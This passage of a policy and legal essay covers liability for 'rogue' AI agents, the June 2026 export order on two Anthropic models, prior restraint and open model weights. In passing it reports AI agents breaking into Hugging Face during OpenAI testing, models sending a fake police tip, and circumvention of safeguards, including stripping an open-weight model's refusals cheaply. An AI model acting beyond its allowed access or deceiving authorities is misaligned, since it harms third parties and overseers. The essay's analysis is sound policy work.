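Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that state negligence and product-liability law might already apply, along with laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Ohm praising the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations. He still wanted new legislation, because he expected that courts would otherwise take years to produce confusing case law, and because criminal statutes depend on human intent. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to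 critical infrastructure. Such a rule would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

There is a good economic argument for strict liability when the harm happens during testing. Outsiders harmed by a test can't negotiate with the developer, and they can't see its logs, so carelessness is hard for them to prove. Strict liability also affects whether a developer runs a risky test at all. Suppose a test is worth 30 to the developer but exposes other people to an expected loss of 50 after every reasonable precaution. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence and runs the test, but under strict liability it expects to pay 50, so it cancels the test or finds a safer way to run it.

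The cancelled test might have revealed something important. If it would also have prevented an expected loss of 40 to the public after the model's release, its total benefit is 70 and the developer should run it. A developer liable only for accidents during testing would still cancel it. A developer also liable for the later harm would count the 40 as its own saving and run the test. Strict liability for testing alone could therefore lead companies to test too little, which is a serious objection to a law limited to testing.

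Republican senators were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Ernst's argument is stronger against rules that delay research than against a duty to pay for damage, because a developer whose agents stay inside the test would pay nothing. The threat of liability could still slow research, since developers would take more care and might cancel some tests.

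Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that many incidents may never become public, which is a problem for every form of liability. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. It found out because OpenAI checked its own systems and told it. A developer that kept quiet might have escaped liability altogether, so liability for testing should be paired with a duty to report incidents.

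A power to shut models down would not have helped much either, because OpenAI first noticed the suspicious activity six days after the main break-in had ended. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that the kill switch bill was a response to the incident.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That position makes sense only if existing law makes them liable, which Weil and Ohm doubt. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but this does not give an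 injured company a right to compensation.

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, propose the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill part of the gap. According to Roll Call, the act would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Under Stanciuc's test, developers would instead be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

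The difference could decide a case like this one. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known serious risk, while a failure to take reasonable steps is closer to ordinary negligence. OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July could well have been unreasonable without being reckless, if the people who made it didn't know how far the agents had gone. The rule for users might matter as much as the one for developers, because OpenAI was also the user when it gave the agents their instructions. A court could ask whether running them without live monitoring was reckless deployment.

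Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a stricter proposal, the CLAIM Act, in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help a third party like Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI's records.

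Howard's objection that developers can't prevent every misuse of a general tool applies to the broad form of the CLAIM Act. That form would be especially hard on developers who publish weights, because they can't supervise how others use them. Both objections are weak when a developer runs its own model on its own computers. Congress could limit strict liability to harm from internal testing and use, but it would then have to address the incentive for developers to test less.

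Neither proposal was close to becoming law in October. Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the Hawley–Murphy bill as already introduced, but on the same day Roll Call called it upcoming. The CLAIM Act was still a draft. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks at the same time as the draft. Both proposals have the same January deadline as the kill switch bill.

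Both proposals could also make companies less candid. OpenAI published the dates of its missed warnings and extracts from the agents' reasoning, which would help someone suing it. A company facing strict liability or criminal penalties might publish only what the law required. American aviation law reduces a similar problem by keeping the safety board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages. Investigators can then establish the cause, while victims prove their claims with other evidence.

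## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

Courts may take years to decide who should pay for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two AI models offline in one evening. On 12 June 2026, a month before the break-in, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The letter relied on export law, which lawmakers designed for goods, software and technical information that leave the country.

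### How export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most American export controls on items with both civilian and military uses. It publishes a list of these items, and each entry shows which destinations require a licence. An exporter looks up the item, then checks where it is going, who will receive it and what they want it for. If the export needs a licence, BIS considers the application together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. For some destinations it applies a "presumption of denial", which means it will probably refuse.

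Export law can also control information. It defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the process for making an advanced chip. Emailing that information abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can read certain designs.

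BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can also send an "is-informed" letter to notify one company that certain exports now need a licence. A letter takes effect at once, and BIS can send it without revealing its concerns to a rival government. But it binds only the company that receives it, and other companies have to guess whether BIS would treat them the same way.

Licensing mistakes are expensive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments. That was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. A company that can't tell whether a customer needs a licence therefore has a strong reason to turn the customer away.

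### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS had already tried to control AI models with a published rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added model weights to its export control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger rule on chips. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, that was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time.

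Companies based in the United States or 18 favoured places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely. Everyone else needed a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also let permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the favoured places work with the weights whatever their nationality, so American laboratories could keep their foreign researchers.

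Open-weight models needed no licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes this to how hard it is in practice to contain weights once a developer has published them. The exclusion was realistic, but it let a company avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. BIS also exempted closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something about as good. If matching that model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would need no licence.

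The rule dealt with closed models built on open-weight ones better than California's SB 53 does. Such a model needed an export licence if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. A company that doubled a downloaded model's training from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have added 6 × 10^25, twice the limit of 3 × 10^25, and needed a licence to export the result. SB 53 would probably not cover that model.

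The rule applied to model weights, not to hosted access, so a customer in Brazil could have kept sending questions to a model whose weights stayed in Virginia. Kaplan's figures on training compute also suggest that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen outside the rule.

Companies never had to comply, because BIS announced two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In June 2026, that unenforced category was still the only published one for AI model weights, and the government's letter to Anthropic relied on other provisions.

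### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 was Anthropic's new public model, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity model behind it. Officials had reportedly learned that people could get around the safeguards and use Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) explains, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its other models stayed available. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, but Anthropic could comply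 at short notice only by shutting the models down.

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The more powerful model therefore came back first, which makes sense because the government could approve a short list of institutions one by one but could not do that for the public.

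On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. His post announcing the withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the agency's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments in exchange. According to DW, one was to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick's vaguer explanation that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

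### The two provisions

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

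The military-intelligence provision fits the government's worry quite well. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them would be valuable to a foreign spy agency, and Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk has a factual basis in the public record. But the provision concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person. A risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence doesn't obviously justify cutting off ordinary users in Canada. The government could reasonably answer that spies use front companies and borrowed identities, so they could easily evade a ban limited to a few countries. Still, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

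The emerging-technology provision is not limited to a few countries, but the statute requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) to ask whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it had skipped it. The government therefore seems to need both provisions, one for the speed of a private letter and the other for worldwide reach, and it is doubtful that it can get the advantage of each without its restrictions.

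Both provisions also require a controlled item. According to Mayer Brown, this may be the first time that Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The legal definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and was not written with large AI models in mind.

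### Whether remote access is an export

The legal argument against the order is strongest on hosted access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting people abroad use software on an American server is not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, this applies only if users cannot download the software and do not otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Someone typing questions into Fable 5 appears to meet these conditions. The opinions were still on the agency's website when BIS sent the letter, and cloud companies had relied on them for years.

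The government can reasonably reply that advisory opinions are not statutes, and that an agency can change its position when technology changes. The software of 2009 did calculations or stored records, and using it taught people little about weapons or hacking. A model can explain how to attack a network or carry out much of the attack. According to Reddie, this argument would require treating giving someone access to an AI capability as similar to giving them controlled technical knowledge. A deemed export could then take place even when the model and the user are both in the United States.

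That reasoning works best for particular answers. If a model tells a foreign user how to make a controlled item, the answer may well be an export of technology. But most users of Fable 5 would never have received such an answer, and the letter required a licence for all of them. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that BIS was responding to what these models could produce for an attacker and not claiming power over AI models in general. The letter's wording allows both readings, which is a problem for any company that employs foreigners or sells AI to them.

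A bill pending in Congress at the time, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, but it is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. On 26 June two House members introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse. One of them, Josh Gottheimer, complained that adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). He meant computing power, but people also rent hosted models.

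The agency's own conduct in November is better evidence. BIS acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres by requiring a licence for the chips themselves, rather than by declaring that renting is an export. The requirement applies if the exporter knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's power over shipments of chips is well established. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows the agency's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

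### The government's case on procedure

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House, as newspapers had reported, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models through a centre for AI standards elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Other departments had not reviewed the order. Kessler said they didn't need to because "is-informed" letters do not go through the same process as licence applications.

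There are good reasons to act this way in an emergency. A formal rule can take months, and a public explanation of how the safeguards failed could have helped attackers. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration also says that Anthropic did not respond seriously when it first heard about the problem. The government eased the order within two weeks and withdrew it in under three, so it did not use the emergency to impose a permanent ban.

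Anthropic complained that it could not respond to evidence it had not seen. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a method that broadly defeated them. It expected someone to find such a method eventually for every developer's models, including its own. It argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over narrow weaknesses, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

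Anthropic had a commercial interest in a lenient standard, but its point about evidence is right. The risk of informing attackers justifies keeping the details from the public, but not from the company that has to fix the weakness. A confidential written explanation would have been a very small burden on the government. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute, so it objected more to how the government used the power than to the power itself.

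Criticism in Congress came from both parties. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

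### The customer's lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington. The company had built its platform on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. The company asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it.

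That act exempts decisions under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. This makes it hard to argue that the department acted hastily or explained itself badly, so Legion is left to argue that the department had no power to act at all. The points about remote access and worldwide scope suit that argument. Judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, but they have split in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over the company's place in the military supply chain. A district judge sided with Anthropic in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and a divided appeals court sided with the government in September, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

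No ruling in Legion's case had become public by early December. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide, because it has withdrawn the order. Erasmus lost its case over the bird flu paper for much the same reason, after the Dutch government had granted the licence. American courts sometimes decide such a case anyway if the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion could cite Kessler's statement to Congress that BIS still has tools to limit the spread of models. If the court dismisses the case, the next developer to receive a letter will be as unsure as Anthropic was about whether the letter is legal.

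### What the shutdown achieved and cost

The order stopped access to the models within hours because they were available only as hosted services, so Anthropic and its partners could refuse every request.

It was much worse at stopping only the intended people. A host can see a customer's billing address and roughly where a request comes from, but neither reveals nationality. Even a passport wouldn't settle every case, because export law generally treats permanent residents of the United States like citizens. Anthropic could have built identity checks, but not in one evening. Reddie adds that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose for the company. That is possible, but a cautious lawyer would have recommended shutting everyone out anyway, given the penalties for guessing wrong.

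The people who lost access included those who use such models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Axios reports that the loss weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, and Semafor reports that European officials resented depending on decisions in Washington. The government effectively acknowledged the harm at home when it restored Mythos 5 first to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

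Anderljung and Hazell's formula gives an idea of how much the exemption mattered. Turning a model off completely prevents all of its misuse and destroys all of its value, so the second ratio in the formula is 1, and the shutdown is worthwhile only if the misuse does more harm than all of the model's uses do good. Suppose that trusted organisations account for 40 per cent of the value and none of the misuse. If they are exempt, the restriction still prevents all of the harm but destroys only 60 per cent of the value, so the ratio rises to about 1.7. A brief total shutdown can still make sense while a developer repairs a serious weakness, since attackers might do most of their damage before the repair.

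The order could prevent much harm only if attackers couldn't use another model instead. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only minor flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If that was true, the order prevented little harm. The four House members asked the department whether it had tested all models against the same standard. They were right to ask, because an export letter to one company leaves its competitors' models available.

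A narrower order might have kept most of the benefit. The department could have named the countries it was worried about, or given Anthropic a few days to verify its most important customers. Either option would have left some gaps, and a delay would have given attackers time to exploit the weakness. But gaps matter less if attackers can get similar help from other models, and the government had not shown that they couldn't.

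### Releases after June

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day of Anthropic's partial reprieve. At the government's request, it gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later releases. Axios reports that OpenAI said the government reviews were not sustainable.

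There was still no standing procedure in mid-July. Kessler pointed to the June executive order, which lets developers voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now know BIS can restrict their models if they don't. Companies that saw Anthropic lose two products in one evening may feel they have little choice. The White House accord of September was also voluntary.

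The November export rule did not create a procedure for models either. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop people using remote computing to get around the limits on American chips and servers. Its threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. By the figures in the 2025 rule, that is about 760 high-end chips of that time. The table compares the November rule with the two earlier attempts at control.

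| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Chips, and closed weights above 10^26 operations | Two Anthropic models, including hosted access | Chips, including those for data centres that serve certain customers |
| Who it aimed to restrict | Mainly companies based outside 19 favoured places | Every foreign person | Mainly companies based in China, Macau and arms-embargoed countries |
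| Form | Published rule, open to comment | Letter to one company | Published rule, open to comment |
| Outcome | Never enforced, mostly removed in November 2026 | Withdrawn after 18 days | In force |

The November rule shows that the department can write a more precise rule when it has time. It distinguishes customers by where they are based and how much computing they use, gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, and allows comments until January 2027. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, so more of the government was involved than in the June letter.

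Mayer Brown suggests a similar approach for models. BIS has a temporary category for items it wants to control before it finishes classifying them, and could use it to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then face the same test and could check a model against it before release. But BIS would have to decide what to measure, and a test of hacking ability is harder to write than a limit on operations. BIS would also need Congress or a court to confirm that it may control hosted access.

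## Publishing dangerous information and open model weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the June export order would have come too late, because people everywhere would have kept their copies. A government that wants to prevent this has to act before publication, which American courts are very reluctant to allow.

### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that closed a newspaper that published scandals, though it said a government at war could still stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971, the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against prior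 restraints.

Courts have several reasons for their presumption against blocking publication in advance. A judge who considers punishment after publication can see what the text said and did instead of having to guess. The public never sees a blocked text, so it can't tell whether the censor was right. Officials also risk little by refusing permission, because people rarely blame them for the lost benefits of an unpublished article. A government that requires licences for speech generally has to set clear standards, decide quickly and give applicants access to a court, where it must justify any refusal.

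### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private citizen came up with it.

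In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge thought the article could help another country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide. He blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly restricting the magazine's speech would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could contribute to nuclear war.

The restraint lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had reached similar conclusions, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then published Morland's article. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it is a weak precedent. The order also relied on a statute written for nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI models.

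### Encryption source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. In the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department refused to let him publish either one.

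In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein. It found that cryptographers use source code to explain and test ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It expressed no view on object code, the version a computer runs and people rarely read. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts and the technology industry have relied on it since.

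Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code for his students. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a rule survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The government had already begun to relax the rules.

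Export controls did not keep encryption inside the United States. PGP, a free encryption program released in 1991, soon reached other countries. Its supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book and scanned the pages into a computer abroad.

### Files for printed guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The gun has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. The State Department ordered the company to remove the files under arms export rules, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times. In 2018 the federal government settled a lawsuit and agreed to allow publication.

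New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed argued that all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026). It held that the First Amendment covers code only when the law restricts a use that involves communicating ideas. The court said judges should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, how they use the code, its purpose and what, if anything, it communicates. It compared code with aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as technical tools even though they contain information.

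The company lost because its complaint never explained what its files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech. In April it refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle what they called a split between appeals courts over when the First Amendment covers code. The Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

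The company still publishes the files, but because of New Jersey's law it now screens visitors and excludes people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. It has no control over the copies that people made in 2013.

### Liability for a murder manual

The fourth case concerned damages after publication. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Press. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

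The First Amendment normally protects people who advocate crime in general terms. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that it did not protect a book of detailed instructions that a publisher sold with the intention of helping criminals. That intention would usually be hard to prove, but Paladin had conceded it for the purposes of the ruling, hoping to win on the First Amendment alone. The company settled in 1999, paid the victims' families and stopped selling the book, but copies of the text are still easy to find online.

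*Rice* could apply to someone who trains a model to commit fraud and advertises it to fraudsters. It would be very hard to use against a developer that publishes a general-purpose model, because knowing that some users will be criminals is different from intending to help them.

### Whether model weights are speech

American courts have not yet decided whether model weights are speech, which is a separate question from whether the text a model produces is speech. The digital rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns as the old encryption controls, because software conveys ideas and technical knowledge as well as performing a function. Rozenshtein quotes a 2024 comment in which civil society groups and academics warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

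The argument is most persuasive for research. Scientists publish weights so that others can check a result or study how a model works, and no written description could replace the numbers. The argument also has some support in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit treated even object code as covered by the First Amendment when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

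Rozenshtein replies that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. A programmer can read a short piece of source code and see what it does, but even an expert can't tell what billions of numbers do without running the model or analysing it with other software. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Giving someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows some exceptions, such as posting weights to protest against regulation. He also accepts that restricting weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models, though most people use hosted ones.

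Rozenshtein has the better argument when a business downloads a model to answer customers' questions, but his argument is weaker when a laboratory downloads the same file to study it. The Third Circuit's test would probably treat these uses differently, even though a single upload serves both. A court would have to decide which use matters more, or lawmakers would have to exempt research.

Whether model weights count as speech may matter less than either side suggests. In *Corley* the court held that the First Amendment covered the DVD software but still upheld the ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the software did. A narrow ban on publishing weights with a proven capability to cause severe harm might survive for the same reason. A licensing system that gave officials wide discretion would be much more vulnerable if courts treated weights as speech. Whatever courts decide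 about weights, a rule that stopped researchers from publishing papers on how to train a model would be a prior restraint on ordinary speech.

### The exemption for published information

Export law mostly avoids this problem by exempting published information. American export regulations generally do not control unclassified technology and software once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions, for instance on an open website, and the publisher does not need permission first. The Dutch court in the bird flu case interpreted a similar European exemption more narrowly and required a licence before publication.

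Since 2020 the American exemption has excluded files that are ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun or its frame, even if they are already online. The government can therefore narrow the exemption when it thinks published software works like a weapon, if it is prepared to defend the rule in court.

The US government chose to leave open-weight models out of its January 2025 rule on model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to trying to "restrict access to the factory while the blueprints are posted online" and calls the problem "effectively unsolvable". That is right for weights already in circulation, but before release the developer has the only copies, and a government could at least require the developer to test the model.

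Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that the current federal review, a voluntary programme, apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by the chip maker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology firms. On safety grounds, open-weight models need review more than hosted ones do, because once a developer has published the weights, it cannot correct a mistake that reviewers missed, as a host could.

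### Open release and hosted access

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, monitor its use, or make anyone install a safer version. If researchers find a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the host may be able to fix the problem for every user within days. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one.

The same loss of control also has benefits. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they can't send to the company behind a closed model, and that academic researchers often need the weights to run rigorous experiments. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, bases much of its case for open models on the record of open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and improve. Competing companies can host the same open-weight model,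 which keeps prices down. Users also don't depend on one supplier or government. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June, but nobody else could have switched off an open-weight model running on their own machines.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness in AI is "neither all or nothing", because a developer can decide separately whether to release each component of a system. For example, it could publish its code and a description of its training data but withhold the weights. Outsiders could then examine what was published, but a hospital that wants to run the model privately would still need the weights.

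An invented example shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a model is worth 100 a year to society if the developer publishes the weights and 80 if it only offers hosted access. The model has some chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes harm of 1,000 for each year people can use it. If the model is hosted, the developer notices the danger after a month and withdraws it. The table gives the benefits minus the expected harm over three years.

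| Chance that the model is dangerous | Open weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 − 30 = 270 | about 237 |
| 5% | 300 − 150 = 150 | about 224 |

Open release is better than hosted access only if the chance is below roughly 2.2 per cent. This comparison assumes that criminals have no equally good model to use instead. The case for open release is stronger if they do, and it would also be stronger if developers could build in safeguards that users could not remove.

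### Safeguards that last after release

Developers usually train a model on a very broad collection of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge remains in the weights, so someone with the weights may be able to recover it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is safer if it never learns the dangerous material.

Researchers built automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They tested whether the protection would last by trying to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards later. The filtering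 did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

This is the most encouraging result so far for open-weight models, but the attack was small. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly one eight-millionth of California's threshold. The experiment is therefore better evidence about attacks by amateurs than about attacks by governments. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

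Filtering training data is also likely to work better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so removing everything relevant would ruin the model as a coding tool.

The evidence from 2026 on safeguards against hacking is much worse. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer. An American company reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of the committees' findings, testers cut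 the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400.

A careful developer should therefore assume that a model has no refusals when deciding whether to publish it. OpenAI did something like this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that this copy was still weaker than o3, a hosted model that it had rated below its "High" risk level. Such a test can't anticipate every later improvement in methods, but it assesses the relevant risk while the developer can still decide not to publish.

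### The House report on Chinese models

No American law can make Zhipu run that test. A Chinese developer can post its weights from China, and an American company can download them without signing a contract or paying anyone. The Republican chairs of the two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating this problem in April and published their report on 20 November 2026.

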